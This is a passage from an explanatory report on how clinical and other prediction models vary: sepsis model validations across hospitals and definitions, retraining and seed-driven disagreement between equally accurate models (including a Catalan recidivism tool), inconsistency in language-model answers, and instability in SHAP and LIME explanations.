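More than twice as many of the same patients count as septic under Sepsis-3 as under SEP-1. The model's AUROC was highest for SEP-1, even though the hospitals had trained it on Sepsis-3. However, an alert was more likely to be right under Sepsis-3 because more patients counted as septic. A hospital that compared products on published AUROCs alone could easily mistake a difference in sepsis definitions for a difference between the products.

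Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran and colleagues' check and concluded that the new version still performed well before treatment. Their results support this for antibiotic and blood culture orders, where they saw little or no loss in performance. But when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This is probably the most important test, because lactate was the most common first order in Kamran and colleagues' data. The new version's AUROC was still much better than the old version's 0.47.

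The definitions used to label sepsis in patient records depend in part on what clinicians do. Sepsis-3, as applied to records, requires a culture order and antibiotics, so a septic patient whom nobody treated is labelled as not having sepsis. If the model also gave that patient a low score, the validation counts the score as correct. Prison risk tools such as Catalonia's RisCanvi face a similar problem, since nobody can label an undetected offence. Physician review of each chart is the usual standard for checking sepsis labels, though physicians also disagree with one another.

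### Other hospitals, other patients

The same model can perform very differently from one hospital to the next. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the first version of the Epic model, covering more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

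Sepsis is harder to detect among very sick patients, partly because they look alike. A fast heart rate and a high white-cell count stand out in someone with a sprained ankle, but many patients in intensive care have both without sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, it was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. The overall figure is high partly because it includes many people no doctor would have suspected of having sepsis.

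The usefulness of clinical signs also varies between hospital services. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) compared nine services of one hospital, using cases that a team of specialists had confirmed as they happened. In the emergency department, 95% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 38% in intensive care, though the smaller number of patients in intensive care could account for part of that difference. Lactate was the only variable associated with sepsis in all nine services.

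Epic designed the second version of its sepsis prediction model so that each health system could tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US systems that had tuned it this way. They set each system's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

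| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

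The first version, run in the background on the same patients, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, so the new one is clearly better. But even after local tuning, a score does not mean the same thing everywhere. A score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but at none of the other sites.

The exclusions in the third row result from missing data. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count, because its tests found those scores too variable. At Michigan, 30% of septic patients met the sepsis definition within that hour and without a count. The validation excluded them, and in practice the model would not have given their doctors reliable scores. How often this happens depends on how quickly a hospital draws and processes blood.

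The AUROC also depends on whether researchers count encounters or individual predictions. The AUROCs in the table use one score per encounter. When Wong and colleagues counted every 15-minute prediction separately, the figures for the whole stay fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many validations of such models evaluate them per patient, for example by using each patient's highest score. The lower figures apply to a nurse who looks at one score at one moment.

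Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed outside tests of all Epic's prediction tools, covering 22 studies at 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65, below Epic's own figure. The tools for predicting readmission and death within a year also fell below Epic's figures, while the one for predicting deterioration on the ward roughly matched them. In every pooled analysis, at least 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between sites rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect. The sepsis average also has a narrower base than its three studies suggest, because two of them come from Michigan Medicine and cover overlapping dates, so some patients are counted twice.

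In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that the studies mostly concerned its first-generation models and that the current sepsis model allows local tuning. This is a fair point about the product, but according to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025, compared with 95 using the second.

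### Changes over time

A model can also go out of date while in use. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared a week shortly before each health system's first COVID-19 patient with a week shortly after. The number of hospital patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, yet daily alerts from the first version rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and many had a new disease that looks like sepsis in its early stages. Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020. The researchers did not check how many alerts were correct. Even so, counting alerts can reveal that something has changed well before the outcomes needed for a proper validation are available.

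A model trained on old records can still perform well on new ones. Duke University's Sepsis Watch, a neural network in use there since 2018, was trained on records from 2014 and 2015, about as old as Epic's. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 emergency encounters from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Without local tuning, its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four sites.

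The labels may help to explain why the model worked so well at new sites. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, defines sepsis as abnormal vital signs or white cells, evidence of organ damage, and an order for a blood culture. Only the order depends on a clinician's judgement, and none of the three depends on billing. The test was also easier, because it covered only patients who arrived through an emergency department, and only their first 36 hours. The model also receives many of the measurements used in the definition, so part of its task is to forecast when its own inputs will cross a set limit. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 16% and 24% of alerts were correct, about the same as for Epic's second version. Despite an AUROC above 0.9, most alerts were false because only about 3% of patients had sepsis.

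### Measurement errors that fall on one group

Measurement errors may affect some patients more than others. A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment absorbs some of that light. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared its readings with direct measurements from arterial blood. When the clip showed a saturation of 92% to 96%, which most doctors would find acceptable, the true value was dangerously low (below 88%) in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

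A risk score that uses oximeter readings will therefore underestimate the risk for some patients, and will do so about three times as often for Black patients as for white patients. As with wrong labels, adding more records of the same kind will not correct the error, and an ensemble will not reveal it.

Validation may also miss errors in oximeter readings. Wong and colleagues' 2026 test included a fairness audit, which found no sign that the second version of Epic's sepsis model worked disproportionately badly for any racial group. Such an audit compares scores with labels taken from the same records. If oximeter readings also help determine who has organ damage, a Black patient with undetected low oxygen gets both a low score and a label of "no sepsis". Because the score and label agree, the audit does not reveal the error. Detecting it requires a better measurement, such as the arterial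 samples that Sjoding and colleagues used.

### Damaging data on purpose

In hospital records, defects come mixed together. Researchers can study one defect at a time by damaging good data in a known way and measuring how much performance drops. De Jong and colleagues did this when they shuffled labels to test uncertainty estimates. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, went much further, adding 100 images with random labels for each correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit. Their network still recognized more than 90% of new digits.

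This happens because random errors spread out evenly. If someone assigns 100 random labels to pictures of a 7, each of the ten digits gets about 10 of them. Adding the one correct label gives "7" about 11, and with enough pictures the network can detect that small lead. Similarly, in the earlier example of mislabelled sepsis cases, a true risk of 5% became 14%, and a true risk of 20% would become 26%. The probabilities are wrong, but the patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC against correct labels would not fall much.

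The errors in Epic's billing labels are not random. If one department codes for sepsis more readily than another, or if doctors overlook sepsis mostly in patients without a fever, a model can learn the pattern. It will then rank patients in the wrong order, however many records it has. The share of faulty labels is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do. Experiments that add random errors probably understate the harm from errors in real records, which are seldom random.

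### Finding the cause, and judging one patient

The 2021 validation showed that Epic's first version performed poorly at Michigan but not why, because the labels, the patients, the hospital's practices and the age of the records all differed from those in development. The second version's improvement is just as hard to explain, because Epic replaced a fixed formula with an ensemble of decision trees, changed the label to Sepsis-3 and let hospitals train the model on their own records, all in one release. All four health systems in the 2026 study had tuned the model first, so Wong and colleagues could not say how it would have performed without tuning. Comparisons that vary one thing, such as Kamran and colleagues' cut-off times or Dutta and colleagues' three definitions, come closer to identifying a cause.

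Accuracy on past records also doesn't measure benefit to patients. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that a commercial model for children performed worse in two emergency departments than its vendor had reported. After the hospitals introduced it, septic children still got fluids about 17 minutes sooner. Deaths also fell, but by too little to rule out chance. MetroHealth, the Cleveland hospital system, reported that emergency patients got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see Epic's warnings.

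A validation measures only how a model performed on a group of patients, which leaves questions about any single patient. Suppose the feverish 70-year-old man is at Michigan and scores 20 on Epic's second version, above the threshold of 14. There, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis, but that figure covers everyone who scored 14 or more, so his own risk could be lower or much higher. The score does not give his risk directly either, since, as Dutta and colleagues point out, a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. And however many past patients the validation included, someone would have to train the model again to find out whether the same method, trained on a different year's records, would have given him a 9 and no alert.

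## Retraining experiments: equally accurate models that disagree about a person

To find out whether the feverish man could as easily have scored 9 as 20, researchers retrain the model many times and compare his scores. Each time, they change only something arbitrary, such as which past patients are in the training records or which random numbers set the model's starting point. They discard any model clearly less accurate than the best, then count the people whose prediction depends on which remaining model the hospital uses.

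Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the *Rashomon effect*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. Such models can work differently inside and still give everyone the same prediction, so the effect does not always lead to predictive multiplicity. When the models do disagree about a loan applicant, an applicant who was refused can fairly ask why the lender didn't use an equally accurate model that would have approved the loan. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), scholars have called this a "crisis of justifiability".

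### A different sample of patients

*Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) measured how much a risk model depends on which patients happen to be in its training data. Riley and Collins used an artificial population, so they knew everyone's true risk. Half of the people had the outcome. One measurement predicted it, and ten others were noise. They drew a random sample, fitted a regression model that could use all 11 measurements, and used it to predict risk for 100,000 people. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of several sample sizes, with the same 100,000 people each time.

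They distinguish four levels at which a model can be stable or unstable. With only 100 people in each training sample, the models were unstable at all four.

| Level | What should stay the same | Result with 100 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Population average | The average estimated risk | 42% to 58% in 95% of models (true value 50%) |
| Distribution | The spread of estimates, and their calibration | Both differed noticeably between models |
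| Subgroup | The average estimate for one kind of person | Mostly 10% to 30% for people with low values of the real predictor |
| Individual | One person's estimate | 14% to 85% for a person whose true risk was about 50% |

Averages become stable with much less data than individual estimates do. The usual formulas for a minimum sample size gave 385 people for this example, which was enough for fairly stable averages and calibration, but individual estimates still varied widely. Even with 5,000 people, the estimate for someone with a true risk of 50% could be about 10 percentage points too high or too low.

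A hospital has only one set of records and does not know anyone's true risk. Riley and Collins therefore recommend the bootstrap, which creates substitute samples from the real one:

1. Draw patients at random from the training records until the new sample is as large as the original, putting each patient back after drawing them. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Build a model from the new sample in the same way as the original, including any automatic choice of variables and settings.
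3. Use the new model to estimate the risk of every patient in the original records.
4. Repeat this at least 200 times and compare each patient's new estimates with the original one.

Suppose the original model gives a patient a 20% risk, and five bootstrap models give 9%, 12%, 18%, 25% and 31%. The five differ from the original by an average of 7.4 percentage points. If doctors treat at 10% or above, only the model that gave 9% would have changed the decision. Riley and Collins call the share of models that change the decision, here one in five, the patient's *classification instability index*.

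Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, ran the check on a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They built it once using the records of all 40,830 patients in a trial and once using a random 500 of those patients.

| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days | 2,851 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.82 |
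| Average change in a patient's estimate | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Average change for the least stable patient | 2.7 points | 14 points |
| Range for a patient whose original estimate was 20% | 15% to 25% | about 0% to 80% |

A developer who looked only at the AUROC might have preferred the model built from 500 patients. Its AUROC was also fairly steady, staying between 0.77 and 0.82 in 95% of the bootstrap models, because the AUROC summarises the ranking of all patients and large changes for a few barely affect it. The average change also obscures these large changes, because most patients had a low risk and low estimates move less.

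As with patient B, disagreement between models affects the decision only when their estimates fall on both sides of the treatment threshold. With a threshold of 10%, some patients in the smaller sample whose original estimate was 20% had a 15% to 20% chance of getting an estimate below the threshold from another model.

The modeller's choices also affect stability. Riley and Collins built a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on one sample of 752 heart attack patients. Patients' estimates changed by 4.7 points on average with the software's default settings and by 1.9 points with shallower trees.

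The bootstrap measures instability only for the population the records came from, and a small or unrepresentative set of records can make a model look more stable than it is. The method also requires training the model 200 or more times, which is often impractical for large neural networks.

### A different random seed

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) kept the training data fixed and changed only the random seed, which set the starting values of the network's last layer. They trained 50 models with each of four network designs on each of five image types: abdominal CT scans, blood cell images, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They trained another 500 models to test the effect of network size, for a total of 1,500.

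To decide which models were equally accurate, the researchers took the best model in each group of 50 and calculated its Clopper-Pearson interval, the range of true error rates compatible with the errors it made on the test images. They counted another model as worse only if its interval did not overlap with that of the best model. With one design, the best breast ultrasound model was wrong on 9.6% of 156 test images, so another model counted as worse only if it was wrong on at least 21.8%. With 3,421 blood cell images, the corresponding figures were 0.7% and 1.4%. By this standard, all but two of the 1,000 models in the main experiment were as accurate as the best in their group.

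"Equally accurate" therefore partly means that the test set was too small to show a difference. Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge that their method is conservative. They also tried McNemar's test, which compares two models on the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong, and it found differences between many more models. For one design on CT scans, only 12% of the other models still matched the best one on the test images. However, some models matched the best in all 20 combinations. A hospital could not easily have picked the best in advance, because models that did well on the validation images often did worse on the test images.

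For each patient, the researchers measured agreement as the chance that two models picked at random give the same diagnosis. If 40 of 50 models call a tumour malignant and 10 call it benign, that chance is 67%. An even split gives 49%, the lowest possible value for 50 models and two diagnoses. The researchers therefore rescaled the measure to run from 0 for an even split to 1 for full agreement, which gives this patient a score of 0.36.

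The share of patients with a score below 1 ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds. A patient falls in this group if even one of the 50 models disagrees with the rest, so the 50% does not mean that the models were closely split on half of the diagnoses. Two randomly chosen models of that same design disagreed on about 11% of breast ultrasounds, which better indicates how often replacing one model with another would change a diagnosis. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends that providers measure and report such conflicts for individual cases, and connects this to the accuracy requirements of the EU's AI Act.

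A larger network increased agreement between retrained models only where it also increased accuracy. On breast ultrasounds, a network with almost four times as many parameters raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of patients on whom all 50 models agreed by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, accuracy and average agreement hardly changed, but the agreement score changed for 13% of the images. A larger network can therefore change which patients get an arbitrary result even when the averages stay about the same.

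Lockfisch and colleagues also tested ensembles that give a diagnosis only when all their members agree and otherwise refer the case to a doctor. For one model design, two single models agreed on 94% of retinal scans, and two ensembles of ten agreed on 96%. The researchers consider the ensemble figures conservative because they leave out cases on which the second ensemble abstained. On breast ultrasounds, ensembles agreed less often than single models for two of the four designs, in one case 88% of the time compared with 90%.

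Abstaining means that fewer patients get a diagnosis from the software. For the patient whose tumour 40 of 50 models classify as malignant, ten randomly chosen models all agree only about 8% of the time, so the ensemble nearly always refers the case. That seems right when the models are this split. But if only one model in 50 disagrees, an ensemble of ten still refers the patient 20% of the time.

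The study did not examine how the predictions affected clinical decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment on that question in college admissions, which a later section covers.

### A prison risk tool

Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Staff use the result in evaluations that judges consider when deciding on parole. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied how much these estimates depend on an arbitrary choice of model.

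They first needed reliable outcomes. RisCanvi predicts whether a person will return to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. Because courts are slow, some people return for a crime they committed before their first sentence, and those returns don't count. Checking this by hand takes so long that the prison system does not do it regularly.

Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a program. Researchers at the Catalan Department of Justice checked random samples of its labels and explained the mistakes. Singh and Castillo then corrected the rules until the labels matched completely. The program also reproduced the existing labels for all releases from 2010 to 2015. The dataset covers 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's training data.

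They then built simple scoring models that add up points for up to 43 facts about an inmate, and required that progress in rehabilitation never raise the score. Ten searches from different random seeds produced 78 models with nearly the same error rate and similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The points assigned to each fact varied considerably between models. Even so, for the 1,881 people released in 2019, two models picked at random gave the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people.

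To judge whether 91% is high, Singh and Castillo worked out the lowest average agreement that any set of models with given error rates could have. If *r* of *K* models are wrong about a person, each wrong model disagrees with each right one, so *r* × (*K* − *r*) pairs disagree. The total is largest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people, which gives:

*lowest average agreement = 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] ÷ [K(K − 1)/2]*

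Here μ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ is the fractional part of μ.

If ten models are each wrong about 30% of people and the errors are spread evenly, three models are wrong about every person, so 21 of the 45 pairs of models disagree about each person and agreement is 53%. If all ten models are wrong about the same 30%, agreement is 100%. Singh and Castillo's basic scoring model was wrong about 35% of the people released in 2019. A set of 78 models with that error rate could have agreement as low as 54%.

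Actual agreement was much higher because the models were mostly wrong about the same people. They disagreed mainly about people whose scores were near the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that the conditions on rehabilitation and group error rates may have excluded models that would have disagreed more. Their search covered only one simple type of model, and another equally accurate model might still change a particular person's prediction.

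Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, also found disagreement concentrated near the threshold in nine credit datasets, using several types of model and a looser standard of equal performance. When the models' average confidence was above 90%, they almost never disagreed. Near 50%, between half and four-fifths of them disagreed with the best model. Disagreement averaged 14% for people with the rarer outcome, such as borrowers who default, and 6% for others. Recalibrating the models reduced disagreement in the five datasets where calibration had been poor. In two datasets with fewer than 1,400 records each, it increased disagreement, because the correction fitted noise in the small samples.

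When the RisCanvi models disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the 78 models assigns. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. They tested the policy on the 2019 releases.

| | Accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly predicted to reoffend | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
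| One basic scoring model | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest risk from 78 models | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

About 545 of the 1,881 people reoffended. Compared with the single scoring model, the policy wrongly flags about 200 fewer people and misses about 77 more who go on to reoffend. Singh and Castillo accept this reduction in public safety for punitive decisions, where a false alarm harms the individual. They do not propose the rule for decisions that offer help. In the sepsis example, taking the lowest of several estimates would leave more septic patients untreated.

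The policy also depends on the number of models. Adding a model can lower a person's score but never raise it, so whoever decides how many models to include also decides how lenient the system is. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* instead uses held-out records to correct the models where they conflict, which increases agreement at some loss of accuracy.

### Asking a language model again

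Most people who use a large language model cannot retrain it, so researchers instead ask it the same question several times, or reword the question, and record how the answers change. This measures variation within one trained model, not between models.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four sets of questions about facts and mathematics. They used another language model to reword each question and kept only the rewordings that passed two automatic checks for identical meaning. They also turned off random sampling, so only the wording could change the answer. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that both versions had the same meaning.

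Average accuracy usually moved by less than five points, but many individual results changed. GPT-4.1 was right on 38.3% of one set of factual questions in their original wording, and on 38.4% when the researchers took the most common result across all wordings. The two results differed for 14% of the questions, but the changes cancelled out in the average. The highest share for any model was 23%. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent.

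Those models are now old, but current ones also vary. *EarthRecord* (2026) describes a test in which each model answered 226 questions about satellite images three times. The six leading models each gave both right and wrong answers to between 5% and 12% of the questions. The table shows three of them and two weaker models.

| Model | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Wrong all three times |
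|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 184 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 174 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 83 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 |

Two models that score about the same on a single run can also differ in consistency. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports first-run scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol that were too close to show which was better. Over three runs, Astra solved all 25 problems in one group every time, while Sol solved only 16 of them every time.

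A language model can also state how confident it is in an answer, but that number depends on how the request is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the request for a confidence score, which moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of the answers across an 80% threshold. If a hospital accepted answers above 80% and sent the rest to a doctor, the programmer's wording would determine whether a doctor saw some of them. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that larger models state steadier confidence across differently worded requests.

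Models are also often highly confident in wrong answers. Across the 20 settings in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), their confidence averaged 91% in correct answers and 81% in wrong ones. This alone does not prove poor calibration, since a calibrated model is still wrong on one in ten of the answers it holds with 90% confidence. But when a model had answered a question wrong, it was about as confident in its own answer as in the correct one when the researchers supplied that instead.

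### Errors that all the models share

Retraining and repetition reveal only errors that change from one attempt to the next. On the satellite questions, GPT-6.1 Sol was right on some attempts and wrong on others for 11 questions, but wrong all three times on 31. On some of those 31, it may have given three different wrong answers, which a user could notice, but probably not on all of them. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, three further samples all supported the original wrong answer in four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by a Claude Sonnet model. These are small numbers, but they show that unanimous answers can be wrong.

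If the correct answers are available, comparing the models' error and disagreement rates gives a rough idea of how many errors they share. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two models trained from different seeds disagree about as often as each one is wrong, if the ensemble they come from is well calibrated. If the models disagree much less often than they are wrong, they must be making many of the same errors. Their image models varied widely in how the two rates compared.

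| Images | Error rate of the best model, by design | Cases on which two random models disagreed, by design |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.6% to 1.1% | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| Abdominal CT | 4% to 7% | 4% to 7% |
| Breast ultrasound | 7% to 12% | 7% to 11% |
| Retinal scans | 6% to 12% | 4% to 6% |
| Chest X-rays | 16% to 17% | 3% to 4% |

A hospital that relied on agreement between its X-ray models to catch errors would miss most of them. The models may make the same errors because they were trained on the same faulty labels, as in the earlier sepsis example. The X-ray training records marked some findings as uncertain, and the researchers changed each of these to a yes or a no using a fixed rule that may often have been wrong.

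The RisCanvi models show a similar pattern. They disagreed about 9% of the time, while the basic scoring model was wrong about 35% of people. Some of that error may come from unrecorded facts about the inmates and some from plain unpredictability, but retraining on the same records cannot separate the two.

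## Repeated explanation runs: one prediction, different reasons

Retraining can show that a patient might have received a different score. Researchers can also rerun the explanation program on the same model, patient record and score to check whether the reasons change. The reasons often change with SHAP and LIME. Both methods use a random sample of altered records and have settings that someone has to choose.

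### How SHAP divides the credit

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which splits the difference between one prediction and a typical prediction among the inputs. If a model estimates sepsis risk from two signs, SHAP gives each sign a share of the difference between one patient's estimated risk and the typical estimate.

| Signs present | Risk |
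|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Fever only | 0.30 |
| Raised lactate only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.70 |

A patient with both signs has a risk 0.60 higher than a patient with neither. To split the 0.60 between the signs, SHAP adds them one at a time and records how much the risk rises at each step, which depends on the order.

| Order | Fever's share | Lactate's share |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first, then lactate | 0.20 | 0.40 |
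| Lactate first, then fever | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average of the two | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The two signs together raise the risk by 0.30 more than the sum of their separate effects, and whichever sign comes second gets credit for all of that extra. Averaging over both orders splits the extra evenly. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game. Lundberg and Lee showed that it is the only way of dividing the credit in which the shares add up to the prediction, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

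Two signs can be ordered in only two ways, but 12 inputs can be ordered in about 479 million, so the software has to sample them. For this patient, the model's prediction would be 0.70 in every run, but a program that tried one random order would give lactate as the main reason half the time. With ten random orders, it would do so in about 17% of runs, and with 100, in fewer than one in 1,000.

A common version, Kernel SHAP, samples combinations of inputs instead of orders, runs the model on each combination, and fits a weighted regression to the results. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make the regression return the exact shares when it uses every combination. Combinations with almost no inputs or almost all of them get the largest weights. With four inputs, for example, a combination of one or three gets twice the weight of a combination of two.

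Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills each gap with values from a set of other patients, called the *background*, and averages the resulting predictions. The shares of 0.35 and 0.25 assume that nobody in the background has either sign. If instead 30% of the background patients have a fever and none has raised lactate, the typical risk is 0.16. The risk when only the raised lactate is known is 0.35, because some of the filled-in temperatures are high. The exact shares become 0.245 for fever and 0.295 for lactate, so lactate now ranks above fever, without any sampling error. Fever is a weaker reason for a high score when many patients in the comparison group also have one.

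Anyone who runs SHAP must therefore choose the background patients, how many to use, and how many combinations to try.

### How LIME fits a simple formula

LIME is a year older. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the patient's record, each with a random selection of inputs removed or changed.
2. Run the model on every copy.
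3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real record.
4. Fit a formula that adds up a few weighted inputs and comes as close as possible to the model's predictions. The weights in the formula are the explanation.

The user chooses the number of copies (5,000 in one of the paper's examples), how quickly a copy's weight shrinks with distance, and how many inputs the formula may contain. The rate at which the weight shrinks has no obvious right value, and it changes the explanation. The table shows the explanation LIME would give for the patient with both signs if it tried all four combinations.

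| Weight lost for each sign removed from the copy | Fever | Lactate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Half | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Nearly all | Close to 0.50 | Close to 0.40 |

The last row shows how much the risk would fall if that sign alone went away. The two figures add up to 0.90, more than the whole gap of 0.60, because each includes the extra effect of having both signs.

Ribeiro and colleagues warned that when a model behaves in a complicated way even for records close to the patient's, there may be no formula of this kind that describes it accurately. They suggested reporting how well the formula fits.

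### Running SHAP again

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP's reasons change from one run to the next. In their opening example, a credit model refuses an applicant a loan with high confidence. In one run of SHAP, the main reasons are the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In a second run on the same model and application, they are savings, current account status and credit history.

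The researchers trained five types of model, from a single decision tree to neural networks, on four datasets. They explained each prediction five times, each time with a new random background of 100 records, a common size in SHAP's own tutorials. For each of the ten pairs of runs, they compared the three inputs with the largest shares.

Some difference between runs is inevitable, so the study set a threshold for a large difference. The threshold was the smallest average difference produced by randomly shuffling a ranking to varying degrees. The table shows how many pairs of runs exceeded it for the neural network with the highest figures.

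| Dataset | Records | Inputs | Pairs of runs with clearly different top-three lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| Income in Virginia | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit (borrowers) | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

The researchers designed the threshold, and a different one would give different percentages. The results for the most important reason do not depend on it. On the German Credit and Diabetes data, the input that ranked highest on average came first in 96% to 97% of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, it came first in only 70% of runs, and the main reason differed between the two runs in 43% of pairs.

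A more common check, measuring the overall distance between two sets of shares, would have missed these changes in order. When Hwang and colleagues used it, almost no pair exceeded the corresponding threshold. If several inputs have nearly equal shares, tiny changes can reorder them, which matters because people mostly read the order.

Confident predictions did not reliably have stable explanations. Explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions (between 40% and 60%) than for confident ones (above 90% or below 10%). But the rankings for confident predictions also changed by amounts close to or above the threshold, and on Give Me Some Credit they sometimes changed more than those for uncertain ones, probably because the shares there are small and close together. A doctor who sees a 97% risk therefore cannot assume that the reasons listed under it are equally certain.

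Giving SHAP more background records helps, at a price. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work in which stability improved as the background grew from 100 records to 1,000. In their own study, explaining 9,000 borrowers once with 100 records took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. (On the two small datasets, retraining the model usually changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. A later section covers instability that explanations inherit from the data or the model.)

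### Grouping ages into bins

Explanations can also change because of a step that people don't usually think of as part of the explanation, such as recording age in bands. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then froze it. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its band, using three, five or ten bands with either equal widths or equal numbers of people. Patel then compared the explanations for the same 120 people.

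Patel first reran each method with nothing changed to see how much the credit given to age varied between runs. Relative to the total credit, it varied about five times as much with LIME as with SHAP. The effect of the bands can be judged against this variation.

| | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of banding (out of 6) that moved age's credit by more than the noise level | 6 | 2 |
| Size of the move, as a multiple of the noise level | 2.4 to 59 | 0.06 to 3.2 |
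| People whose credit for age changed a lot while their predicted class stayed the same | 45% to 94% | 0% to 55% |

Without the reruns, LIME would have seemed to respond to all six ways of banding. LIME's software also groups numbers into four ranges by default, so Patel had to switch off this grouping for a fair comparison.

SHAP's larger response is not necessarily a fault. With three bands of equal width, the model treated everyone under about 41 as a 29-year-old, and this change in its input moved its predictions slightly. SHAP's shares must add up to the prediction, so they have to change with it, whereas LIME's formula has a constant term that can change instead. The model's accuracy stayed almost the same, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not know that most explanations had changed.

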